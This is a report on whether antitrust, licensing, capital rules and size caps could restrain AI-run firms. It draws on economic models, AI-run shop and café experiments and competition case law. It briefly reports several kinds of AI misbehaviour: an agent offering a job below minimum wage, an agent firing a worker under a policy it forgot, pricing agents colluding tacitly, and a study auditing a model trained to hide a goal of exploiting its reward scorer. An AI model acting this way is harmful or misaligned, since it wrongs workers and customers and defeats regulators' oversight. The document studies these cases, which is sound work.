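# Antitrust, licensing and capital limits as checks on the growth of AI agents and AI-run firms

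## Why might an AI-run firm keep growing without limit?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps, such as buying, selling or signing contracts, with little supervision. An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents make the everyday decisions, whoever legally owns it. Some people expect such firms to reinvest whatever they earn and eventually outgrow everyone else. Laws already limit the size or power of human-run firms: taxes, licensing, capital and insurance rules, and antitrust law, which restricts mergers and monopolies. Whether the same laws could hold back an AI-run firm depends on how it would grow.

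Agents can receive very general instructions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, cites a test that the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Agents have no legal identity today, so whatever an agent earns belongs to its principal, the person or company it acts for.

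Hadfield and Koh describe two ways in which lawmakers could make agents accountable. They could require a registered human or company to answer for everything an agent does. But courts seldom hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" will fail to foresee much of what it does. Alternatively, lawmakers could make agents legal persons, as they did with corporations, and require them to hold assets that a court could seize. The worry about growth applies even without this second reform, because a corporation can already own property indefinitely, and its human shareholders may do little more than approve what the agents propose.

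### The argument for unlimited growth

The argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and staff, so an agent has a reason to acquire them whatever its goal. If the goal is open-ended, meaning that more resources always serve it better, the agent never has a reason to stop, and it reinvests its gains instead of paying them out. Competition then favours agents that do this, because they end up with most of the capital.

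A firm that earns a return *r* on its capital and reinvests a share *b* of that return grows at a rate of *r* × *b* a year. If two firms start at the same size and both earn 10% a year, but one pays half its profits to its owners and the other reinvests all of them, the second will be about four times as large after 30 years.

An AI could keep expanding a firm without limit just by following its instructions. "Earn the highest return you can" is an open-ended goal, and investors routinely give it to human fund managers.

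The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes give a more formal version in a 2023 model, which Hadfield and Koh summarise. Machines in the model can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from machines that work as intended. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

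This argument is theoretical and can fail at several points. Many goals are modest, and an agent told to keep one office stocked with snacks has little reason to expand. Owners may insist on dividends. The model by Ely and Szentes depends on the assumption that nobody can identify the fast copiers, which rules on identifying and testing agents would try to change. The arithmetic above also assumes that the firm still earns 10% when it is a thousand times larger, which human firms have rarely managed.

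### What has kept human firms from growing forever

Economists have asked for almost a century why one big firm does not produce everything. Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the chance of monopoly profit is a "powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion", so something must be holding firms back. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that it was the cost of coordination. A firm takes on a task when organising it in-house costs less than buying it on the market, but each added task makes the firm harder to manage, until the next one is cheaper to buy. Later economists added agency problems. Managers and employees have interests of their own, owners cannot see everything they do, and each new layer of management adds more people to watch.

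Hadfield and Koh suspect that these obstacles are intrinsic to humans rather than to firms. People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words, whereas agents can pass information to one another almost instantly. Most people also dislike work, but a designer can, at least in principle, train an agent to have no wish to shirk, which would remove much of the cost of monitoring.

Growth might even improve such a firm. It can train its agents on data from their own work and copy each improvement to all of them. Skills learned in one industry may carry over to the next. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh. In that model, when organisational costs fall and markets come to value similar skills, the economy shifts quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate across a vast range of industries.

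They state all this conditionally, and their own chapter gives reasons to doubt it. Developers cannot be sure what goal their training has produced in an agent, so the owner of ten thousand agents still faces the agency problem of finding out whether they are doing what the owner wants. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. A copy supervising another copy may therefore share its blind spots, whereas a human supervisor has different blind spots from the person being supervised.

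### The prediction of larger firms

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reach a similar forecast by different reasoning. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot, who often cannot write it down. The same argument explains why a chain of cafés leaves some decisions to its branch managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say AI weakens Hayek's argument by turning local know-how into data that can be sent to headquarters, and by letting headquarters process far more of that data.

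Their model has a headquarters and *N* local managers, each with one site. The number λ measures how much more an investment yields when headquarters coordinates the sites. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of an investment's value that a manager could realise without headquarters. *K* is the number of sites that headquarters has the capacity to process. Once local knowledge can travel, and if all managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more value when

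λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten sites and an α of 0.2, coordination has to multiply returns more than sixfold for the condition to hold if headquarters can handle only two sites, but a gain of about 25% is enough if it can handle all ten. Better AI raises *K*, the number of sites headquarters can handle, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms on average, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

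The early evidence they collect fits the prediction, though most of it concerns ordinary information technology. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies already used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The market share of the four largest US retailers rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017.

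Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that work against larger firms. Rare situations leave little data to learn from, distant controllers sometimes react too slowly, and competition rules can keep firms apart even where merging them would be efficient. Their model compares two ways of owning a given set of sites and does not include growth, so it supports the prediction that firms will get bigger much more strongly than the prediction that a firm will grow without limit.

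### The case that AI will stay competitive

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, argue against the fear of concentration in one important market. A natural monopoly exists where a single firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Several scholars have warned that AI fits the description, because training a leading model costs a fortune while answering one more question costs almost nothing. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the fortune buys only a short lead. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a clearly better model whose training had cost just over $5 million. (Critics object that this figure leaves out the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that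 others can now repeat the result at the lower price.)

They expect such fast followers to persist for two reasons. The cost of training a model of a given ability has been halving roughly every eight months. Ability also rises slowly with computing power, so a model nearly as good as the best one needs only a fraction of the computation.

Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems in virtual environments and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Well-built environments are scarce, and having more users does not supply them. User data therefore does not give the leader the kind of advantage seen in social media, where more users make a service more valuable to everyone on it. New abilities also quickly become commodities. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the small units of text in which developers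 bill for AI) for its model o3 in early 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August.

The essay covers companies that sell general-purpose models, not firms that agents run, and it excludes chips, cloud computing and companies that own several layers of the industry. Its implications for AI-run firms are mixed. If anyone can rent nearly the best agent, no firm wins merely by having a clever one, and competition should reduce the profits that a firm needs to reinvest. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep about 1% of it. But cheap agents also mean many more AI-run firms, and the advantage then goes to whoever holds what rivals cannot copy, such as land, chips, licences or a large starting fortune.

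### How well agents run businesses now

The longest-running public test of an AI-run business is a snack shop that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. An agent called Claudius ran the shop, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

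Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including a customer database and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. It expanded because staff elsewhere had felt left out, and retained profits did not fund the move. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and a human checked every purchase. The agents were also easy to mislead. They nearly agreed to a contract for the future delivery of onions at a fixed price, which US law forbids, and one of them, Claudius, offered a staff member a security job at less than the minimum wage.

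In a part of the experiment that bears on the limits to firm size, Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. This extra layer of management cost almost nothing but was nearly useless. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same underlying model and sharing its weaknesses.

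In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000 and a café in Stockholm, where human baristas do the physical work. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes, which nothing on the menu used, apparently because it lost track of earlier orders. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods by mid-May and spent more than $16,000. Start-up costs explained some of the gap, but *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still unprofitable in November. On most days it logged fewer than ten purchases, and on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

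The company's San Francisco shop, Andon Market, has done no better. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) relays a local reporter's account from September that the store had no customers and was losing money fast. The month before, its manager, an AI agent called Luna, had dismissed an employee for arriving late to 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, and *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

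So none of these businesses comes close to the firm in the argument. They are also a harsh test, since most human managers would fail too with a café that gets ten customers a day. A broader measure is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time managed 2.5%, a result now more than a year old. Each project comes with a client, a brief and an end date, so the index doesn't test whether an agent can find its own clients or keep track of last month's orders, as a business must. Still, Claudius's loss-making weeks largely disappeared during 2025, with newer models and better tools, so the losses in Stockholm and San Francisco may be a poor guide to what agents will manage in a few years.

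### What a legal check could do

The available checks apply to different parts of the argument. Some block a particular step in a firm's growth. Merger control can stop it from buying a rival, and structural separation bars it from owning two kinds of business at once, such as a marketplace and the shops that sell there. A size cap is less targeted and limits a firm's assets or market share regardless of how it grew.

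Registration and licensing control entry, so an agent with no identified owner or no permit cannot open a bank account or take on customers. Capital requirements, bonds and compulsory insurance make risks expensive, because the owners must put up their own money or pay an insurer before the agent can take them. Taxes slow growth directly. In the example of the two firms, a 50% tax on profits would cut the growth of the firm that reinvests everything from 10% a year to 5%. It would also halve the growth of its more generous rival, so the gap between them would keep widening unless the tax rate rose with a firm's size.

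## Can antitrust law stop a firm that grows on its own?

Antitrust law mostly cannot stop a firm that grows on its own, because it does not limit size as such. It bans agreements between firms not to compete, conduct by a powerful firm that shuts out rivals or exploits customers, and mergers that harm competition. A firm that reinvests its profits and wins customers with better or cheaper products does none of these things, however large it becomes.

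### What the law forbids

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, such as price-fixing. An agreement needs at least two independent parties, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as a single party. Ten thousand agents working for a single firm can therefore coordinate all their prices without breaking section 1.

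Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it illegal to monopolise a market. The 1945 *Alcoa* ruling came closest to treating growth itself as an offence. Alcoa supplied about 90% of the new aluminium ingot sold in the United States. Judge Learned Hand accepted that a firm could become a monopoly innocently, because its rivals had dropped out or it was better than they were. But Alcoa had kept building capacity ahead of demand, so every newcomer faced a large rival already equipped to serve the extra customers. Hand held that this was enough to break the law. An AI-run firm that put all its profits into new capacity would be acting much as Alcoa did.

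Later decisions largely ended that approach. In *Grinnell* (1966), a case about burglar and fire alarm services, the Supreme Court set out the test that US courts still use. A firm breaks the law only if it has monopoly power and gained or kept that power wilfully, rather than through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell lost because it had bought up rivals and agreed with others to divide territories. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, dismissed a complaint against DuPont that resembled the one against Alcoa. DuPont had a cheaper way of making a white pigment and had built enough capacity to capture most of the expected growth in demand.

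*Trinko* (2004) gave successful monopolists further protection. Telecommunications law required Verizon to let rivals use its local telephone network, and a customer of one rival complained that Verizon had deliberately given those rivals poor service. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law itself imposed no such duty to help competitors. It added that having a monopoly and charging monopoly prices is lawful, since the prospect of high prices encourages firms to innovate. On this reasoning, an AI-run firm may keep its best agents, data and software to itself.

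European Union law makes a similar distinction. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans abusing a dominant position, but not holding one. The Court of Justice confirmed this in its 1983 *Michelin* ruling, but added that a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to damage the competition that remains. EU law defines abuse more broadly than US law does, and can treat unfairly high prices as an offence, for example. EU law also presumes dominance from a market share of 50%, which is less than US courts usually require. But the normal penalties are fines and orders to change behaviour, so a dominant firm that behaves well can keep growing.

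### Why merger control misses organic growth

Merger control is the only part of antitrust law that deals with size in advance. Above certain thresholds, firms must notify the authorities before they combine, and the authorities can block the deal or attach conditions.

Merger control can restrain a firm that buys its rivals but not one that grows on its own, as a small German case shows. SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes how the road builder Strabag bought a regional rival, Stumpp, in March 2026. Together they would have held well over 40% of the local asphalt market, the level at which German law presumes dominance. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, therefore made Stumpp sell one of its mixing plants before the deal could close. If Strabag had reached the same share by building its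 own plants, it would not have needed permission.

The merger test based on the standard measure of concentration also misses firms that grow on their own. The measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of all the market shares in a market, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Under their 2023 guidelines, the US agencies presume harm when a merger raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. If two firms with 15% each merge, the index rises by 30² − 15² − 15² = 450 points. A firm that grows from 15% to 30% by winning customers ends up just as large, but the test doesn't apply because there is no merger.

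Human-run firms often buy rivals because developing their own trained staff, know-how or software would take too long. An AI-run firm can copy agents it has already trained, so it has less need to buy rivals. Merger control would still slow it down wherever it needs something it cannot copy, such as a brand, a mine or a network of users. Meta, for instance, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 rather than relying only on its own services.

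The German government also plans to check fewer deals. Its bill would raise the worldwide sales threshold for notification from €500 million to €750 million, and the main domestic threshold from €50 million to €75 million. According to SZA, the Bundeskartellamt objected that the domestic change could leave a gap in its ability to prevent the build-up of economic power.

### A firm that is moderately large everywhere

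To test whether a firm is dominant, economists first define a market, usually as the smallest group of products for which a single seller could profitably raise prices by 5% or 10%. They then work out the firm's share of that market. The firm's business in other markets counts only if it strengthens the firm's position in this one.

If an AI-run firm held 15% of each of 200 unrelated markets, and each market had sales of $50 billion a year, the firm's annual revenue would be $1.5 trillion. That is more than any company takes in today, but the firm would not be dominant in any of those markets. It could also merge with a similar firm without changing the concentration index in any market, as long as the two sold in different markets.

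Germany has partly filled this gap. Section 19a of its competition act allows the Bundeskartellamt to designate companies of exceptional significance across markets and then forbid them particular practices. It used this power in 2026 against Amazon, which had been hiding or removing retailers' offers that it considered too expensive. SZA reports that Amazon had to give up €59 million in gains. But section 19a applies only to companies with substantial business in platforms or networks, so a conglomerate of AI-run factories would probably fall outside it. A designated company also remains free to grow, as long as it avoids the forbidden practices.

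### Crane's case that antitrust will fail

In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, University of Michigan law professor Crane (2024) makes the most far-reaching argument that these gaps will widen. He expects AI, robotics and related technologies to make most of antitrust law obsolete within years or decades. He says the law rests on four assumptions, which he calls pillars.

One is that competitive markets provide the best information. Prices show what people want, and competition shows which producers are efficient. Crane thinks AI systems will learn to predict both directly, and may come to shape what people want.

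Antitrust law also relies on competition to give managers an incentive to serve customers, because nobody can reliably read their motives. Crane argues that AI is different because people write down its objective, which a regulator can then inspect. He accepts that the steps by which an AI reaches a decision are obscure.

The third pillar is that monopoly can be avoided at a tolerable cost. Crane doubts this because AI systems improve as they gather data, and because what they learn in one field may carry over to others. A system built to write insurance policies might learn to prevent fires, then to build houses, then cars, then aircraft. He cites a 2019 study in which an AI's performance did not decline as it learned more video games, though doing business in several industries is a much harder test.

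The last is that courts can recognise and punish bad conduct. Crane imagines an ice cream machine on a beach, told to maximise profit but never to charge less than it costs to make one more ice cream. The machine learns to cut its prices almost to that cost whenever another vendor turns up, and the other vendors stop coming. US law treats pricing as predatory only if it is below cost, so the machine has driven out its rivals legally. Agents might also learn to keep prices high together without agreeing to.

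Crane thinks merger control will survive longest, because firms must still ask permission to merge. Eventually, though, firms that can expand indefinitely will not need to merge.

Crane gives two reasons why governments will not just force such firms to stay small. The first is practical. A court can forbid a merger or a cartel, but it cannot easily undo a lead that comes from a far better product. Crane compares this to "telling an elephant to stop growing". The second is political. Voters want an economy of small firms only if they don't have to give up too much for it. The break-ups of Standard Oil and AT&T did consumers little harm, because those companies were already larger than efficiency required. Crane thinks voters would refuse to break up an AI-driven giant if it meant giving up lifesaving medicines and much lower prices.

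The elephant comparison proves less than it seems to, because governments can order a firm to sell factories, license its software or turn away customers if they are willing to accept the loss. So the conclusion depends mostly on the political argument, which is stronger the further the largest firm is ahead of the next one. If Goldstein and Salib are right that rivals soon match the best AI models at a fraction of the cost, splitting up the leader might do voters little harm. Crane acknowledges that the returns to scale may flatten out, and calls his predictions speculative.

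### Regulating what an AI is told to do

Crane considers several replacements for antitrust. The law could require a monopolist to run its divisions as rivals, with a separate AI in charge of each, but he expects the AIs to learn to collude, and the same owners would still hold all the power. Regulators could set the firm's prices to cover its costs plus a reasonable profit, as they have done for electricity and telephone companies. That works badly for a firm that makes thousands of products with the same software, because nobody can say how much of the software's cost belongs to each. Price regulation also gives the firm little reason to improve.

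He therefore proposes to regulate the AI's objective. The AI might have to maximise total surplus (the combined gains of buyers and sellers from trade) instead of profit, then divide it between owners, workers and customers by a set formula. Regulators would check the objective of a dominant firm's AI before the firm used it, then monitor the results with their own AI tools. The AI would have to work out how to meet the objective, so regulators would not have to do the hardest calculations.

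Requiring an AI to maximise total surplus would change who benefits from a giant firm but would not make the firm smaller. Total surplus is an open-ended goal, so the AI would have as much reason to expand as one that maximises profit. A regulator worried about growth would need to add a limit, for example by confining the firm to certain products or making it pay out all profits above a certain level.

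The proposal also relies on the claim that an AI's objective is easy to read. This is true of a simple pricing program, but knowing the objective may not help much. Crane cites research by the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes on programs that learn to set prices. Programs that learned only from the prices they had tried tended to end up charging monopoly prices, while those that also worked out what other prices would have earned tended towards competitive ones. Both kinds were trying to maximise profit, so a regulator who read only their objectives could not have told them apart. Crane concedes in a footnote that an objective does not make an AI's output easy to predict.

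The objective of an agent built on a language model is harder to find, because the agent has not only written instructions but also tendencies that it picked up in training and that nobody wrote down. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that such tendencies can differ from the written objective, using a much simpler AI that played a video game. In training, they rewarded it for reaching a coin, which always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ignored it and ran to the end. Someone who had read the reward formula would have wrongly concluded that the AI was trying to reach the coin.

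In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tried something closer to a regulator's inspection. They trained a language model with the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, all of which could examine the model's internals and training data. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed. Inspection may be possible, but a regulator would need full access to the model and skilled investigators, and would still have no guarantee of finding everything.

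For many AI-run firms the obstacle will be simpler, because the instruction is likely to be some version of "maximise long-run profit", which anyone can read and no antitrust law forbids.

### Breaking up firms that have done nothing wrong

A no-fault remedy is an order to change or break up a firm without proof that it broke the law. It is the obvious way to check a firm that grows lawfully, and several countries have considered or adopted one.

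The United States came closest to using antitrust law against firms that had grown on their own between 1968 and 1973. A task force appointed by President Lyndon Johnson and led by the law professor Phil Neal proposed a law for large industries in which four or fewer firms had held at least 70% of sales for years. Courts could have cut each leading firm's market share to 12% or less. Senator Philip Hart's Industrial Reorganization Act, introduced in 1972 and 1973, went further. It would have presumed monopoly power if four or fewer firms had half of a market, if rivals had not seriously competed on price for three years, or if a company had earned more than 15% on its owners' capital, after tax, for five years in a row.

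The profit test could have covered a firm that was highly profitable without being dominant in any market. But it would not have covered the firm in the earlier example that earns 10% a year and reinvests all of it. Hart's bill would also have let a company stay intact if it showed that a break-up would sacrifice substantial economies of scale, which the kind of firm Crane describes could easily have done. Congress passed neither proposal. From the 1970s, courts and officials increasingly accepted the view of the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers who argued that concentrated markets often work well.

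The United Kingdom has had such a power for decades. Its competition authority can investigate a whole market, decide whether some feature of it harms competition, and order remedies that include the sale of businesses. The best-known case is that of BAA, which owned several British airports, including Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted, the three used by about nine in ten of London's air passengers. The government had privatised the airports as a single company in 1987, so BAA had not schemed to acquire them. In 2009 the Competition Commission ordered it to sell Gatwick, Stansted and either Edinburgh or Glasgow, and after several appeals BAA completed the last sale in 2013. The commission's successor concluded in 2016 that the new owners had competed for airlines and improved their service, and estimated that the benefits would reach about £870 million by 2020.

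Airports are easy to separate, though, because each has its own runways and customers. An AI-run firm might be even easier to divide in one respect, since every successor could receive a full copy of its agents. But those agents would still have the same goals and reinvest in the same way. If a firm is split in half and each half grows by 10% a year, both reach the original firm's size in about seven years. One break-up would therefore only delay the growth, and a government that wanted to prevent it would have to order break-ups repeatedly.

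### Germany's section 32f

Germany introduced a similar power in 2023, in section 32f of its competition act. After studying a sector, the Bundeskartellamt can find a "significant and continuing malfunctioning of competition" and order remedies, even if no company has broken the law. It can force the sale of parts of a business, although the 2023 law reserved this for dominant companies and those designated under section 19a. The malfunction may lie in one market or several, so the power is better suited than ordinary dominance law to a firm active in many industries.

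In March 2025 the authority used this power for the first time, on the wholesale fuel trade. Bundeskartellamt (2025) explains that the authority's study of the sector had found no specific violations. But the authority was worried that two price information services, Argus Media and S&P Global, publish such detailed market data that fuel sellers might be able to keep prices high without making an agreement. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said that traditional competition law reaches its limits when the problem lies in the structure of a market.

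Argus Media and S&P Global appealed against the Bundeskartellamt's orders to hand over information, and in April 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf ruled that they need not comply until it had decided their appeals. According to SZA, the court doubted that the authority could demand information in such proceedings. It also doubted that the two services could be made responsible for correcting problems in a market where they do not trade, and thought the law protecting journalists' sources might cover them. The Bundeskartellamt took the matter to the Federal Court of Justice and, as of July 2026, had suspended the case in the meantime.

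Parliament had meanwhile strengthened the power as part of an emergency law on fuel prices that took effect on 1 April 2026. DIHK's *Tightening of § 32 f GWB* (2026), a statement by the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry and eight other business associations, describes the bill's changes. The Bundeskartellamt had previously needed one decision to establish the malfunction and another to impose a remedy, and companies could challenge each in court. The bill merged the two decisions and dropped the rule that a company must have contributed significantly to the problem before the authority could impose a remedy on it.

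The associations wanted Parliament to abolish section 32f instead. They argue that companies cannot avoid an order that does not depend on wrongdoing, and that the risk of one will discourage investment, especially by newcomers. The objection is serious, because the threat of a break-up might deter rivals that could keep a dominant firm in check. Any no-fault power carries this risk, since it has to be able to reach firms that have obeyed the law. The change did not resolve the Düsseldorf court's doubts, which it extended to the new version. More than three years after Germany created the power, the Bundeskartellamt has not yet used it to impose a remedy.

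### What authorities say about agent markets

Competition authorities have so far paid more attention to the companies that sell agents than to firms that agents run. The most detailed study, *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* from France's Autorité de la concurrence, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026.

That figure comes from the research company Sensor Tower. Tech Digest's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% as AI competition intensifies* (2026) reports shares of 46.4% for OpenAI's ChatGPT, 27.7% for Google's Gemini, 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude and less than 5% for each of the others. These shares put the concentration index above 3,000, far above the 1,800 points at which US agencies consider a market highly concentrated. But ChatGPT held more than half the market as recently as January, so its lead is not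 secure. The figures also cover AI assistants in general, so they are a poor guide to who supplies the agents that could run a business.

The authority found that starting to sell an agent is fairly easy but expanding is much harder. A newcomer can rent a model from another company or download one that its developer has released. To reach many users, however, it has to compete with companies that build agents into products people already have, as Microsoft does with Copilot in Office and Google does with Gemini in Android phones. Running agents is also expensive. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hold 84%* (2026) relays the opinion's estimate that a complex task carried out by an agent costs about $1.20 on average, whereas a single chatbot answer cost 4 cents in 2023. Every use adds to the total cost, which counts against Crane's expectation that AI-driven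 firms will be able to serve ever more customers at almost no extra cost.

The authority is mainly concerned that agents could become hubs through which most online trade has to pass. If enough people shop through an agent, shops have to be available there, and the agent becomes more useful to shoppers as more shops join. The agent also remembers its users' preferences and past purchases, which makes switching inconvenient. The company that controls the hub can then decide which shops people see, and can favour its own. Goldstein and Salib argue that rivals quickly catch up with the best models, but this does not address the concern. The hub's strength would come from its users and shops, and a rival could match its model without having either.

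For now this is mostly a forecast. Agents account for less than 5% of visits to shopping sites, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, the press release on the opinion, which forecasts 20% to 25% by 2030. Google and OpenAI have each launched a technical standard for purchases by agents, but PPC Land reports that a scan of more than three million websites in May 2026 found only 26 that had adopted Google's.

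If the forecast is right, the hub itself may be the firm to worry about. An AI-run shop or factory would have to sell through the hub and might also rent its agents from the company that runs it. That company could then take a large part of the shop's or factory's profits. Existing law can deal with some of this. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to give rival AI assistants access to WhatsApp again while it investigates whether Meta abused its position by shutting them out.

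The French opinion is only advisory and does not accuse any company of breaking the law. It recommends that authorities make full use of existing rules and watch the stakes that large technology companies take in rival agent developers, since such deals can bring firms under common influence without a full merger. It also calls for open technical standards and for users to be able to move their data between agents. None of its six recommendations would limit how large a company may become. The Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a summit of G7 competition officials, held in Paris on 4 December 2026, on the related subject of key inputs for AI.

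## Have hard caps on company size worked?

Unlike antitrust law, a legal cap on size can bind a firm that has done nothing to harm its rivals. Few government caps have covered organic growth, which comes from a firm's own sales and reinvested profits. The only one that clearly stopped such growth was the limit that the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), placed on the bank Wells Fargo from 2018 to 2025. Most older laws instead limited the capital a company could raise, the kinds of business it could combine, or something similar.

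### Capital limits in state charters

In the nineteenth century a US business needed a state charter to become a corporation, and many states capped the capital a charter could authorise. Justice Louis Brandeis described these caps in his 1933 dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, a Supreme Court case about a Florida law that charged chain stores higher licence fees the more shops they had. According to the dissent, New York at first allowed some businesses no more than $100,000, and its ceiling was still $2 million in 1881 and $5 million in 1890. Massachusetts limited manufacturers to $500,000 until 1871 and to $1 million until 1899.

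These limits applied to the capital a company could raise by issuing shares, and generally did not count retained profits. Many states also limited borrowing, often to the amount of the share capital, which made it hard to grow quickly with outside money. An AI-run firm that funded its growth from profits could have kept expanding without breaking either rule.

Brandeis blamed the end of the limits on competition between states, a race he called one "not of diligence but of laxity". From 1888 New Jersey let corporations own shares in other corporations, and it later made clear that they could do all their business elsewhere. Large companies moved their legal homes to New Jersey. New York dropped its ceiling in 1890, after businesses had begun to leave, and in 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric because the company would otherwise have gone to New Jersey. By 1904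 the seven largest trusts (giant business combinations) were all New Jersey corporations. Some states kept their ceilings longer, Michigan until 1921 and Missouri until 1927.

The economic historian Lamoreaux (2023), in *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age*, thinks scholars have greatly exaggerated this race. Her survey of the laws for manufacturers in seven industrial states shows that only three had a ceiling on capital in the 1870s, although Brandeis wrote that such limits were "long universal". Ohio had dropped its limit in 1852, long before New Jersey began to compete. Only small states could earn enough from charter fees to make competing worthwhile, and she argues that most others were slowly updating their laws as the typical scale of industry grew. Whichever account is right, the states had set their caps as sums of money, so the caps became stricter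 each year as the economy expanded.

Companies also got round the rules without moving. Ohio barred corporations from owning shares in one another, so the shareholders of the firms that Standard Oil took over handed their shares to a single board of trustees. Lamoreaux recounts that Standard controlled about 90% of US oil refining through that board by the early 1880s. Ohio's Supreme Court ordered the company to leave the trust in 1892, and Standard reorganised under New Jersey law.

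### Utilities, banks and Indian industry

By the early 1930s three corporate groups controlled nearly half of the electricity that private companies generated in the United States, through holding companies that owned other holding companies. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required the Securities and Exchange Commission to confine each group to one connected system in one region, and to allow no more than two layers of holding companies above a utility. The number of holding companies under the Act fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958.

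The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 limited the structure and geographic reach of utility holding companies, but a utility could still grow as fast as demand in its region. Congress repealed the Act in 2005, after the industry argued that it discouraged investment and that other regulation had made it unnecessary. The repeal took effect in February 2006. The next month Berkshire Hathaway, which already controlled a utility in the Midwest, completed its purchase of PacifiCorp, which served six western states. The Act was easy to apply because power lines are fixed in place. A firm that sells software or advice has no natural region, so a similar law for AI-run firms would have to confine them to an industry instead.

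The Glass-Steagall provisions of the Banking Act of 1933 confined firms to an industry but did not limit their size. They separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which issue and trade securities. J.P. Morgan remained a commercial bank, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley, an investment bank.

The separation weakened well before Congress repealed it. One provision allowed a bank to have an affiliate in the securities business if the affiliate was not "engaged principally" in it. In 1987 the Fed decided that such an affiliate could earn up to 5% of its revenue from otherwise forbidden securities work, and by 1996 it had raised the limit to 25%. Citicorp merged in 1998 with Travelers, an insurer that owned an investment bank, and Congress lifted the ban on such groups the following year. A related rule in the Bank Holding Company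 Act still bars companies that own banks from owning most other kinds of business. Rules of this kind could matter for AI-run firms, because much of the fear about these firms is that skills learned in one industry will carry over to the next.

India's Monopolies and Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1969 was the only one of these older laws that covered organic growth. A company needed the central government's permission for any large expansion if it and its connected companies had assets of at least 200 million rupees, then about $27 million. Much smaller companies also needed permission if they dominated a market. An expansion counted as large if it would raise assets or output by 25% or more, even if the company paid for it entirely from its own profits.

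Firms could often get permission, so the threshold worked more like a licence requirement than a ceiling. The two largest business groups, Tata and Birla, more than doubled their assets in the 1970s, partly because of inflation. India also had a separate system of industrial licences, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the 1969 Act. The government raised the threshold fivefold in 1985 and abolished the approval requirement in 1991, when a shortage of foreign currency led it to dismantle many of its controls on industry.

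### The two 10% limits on US banks

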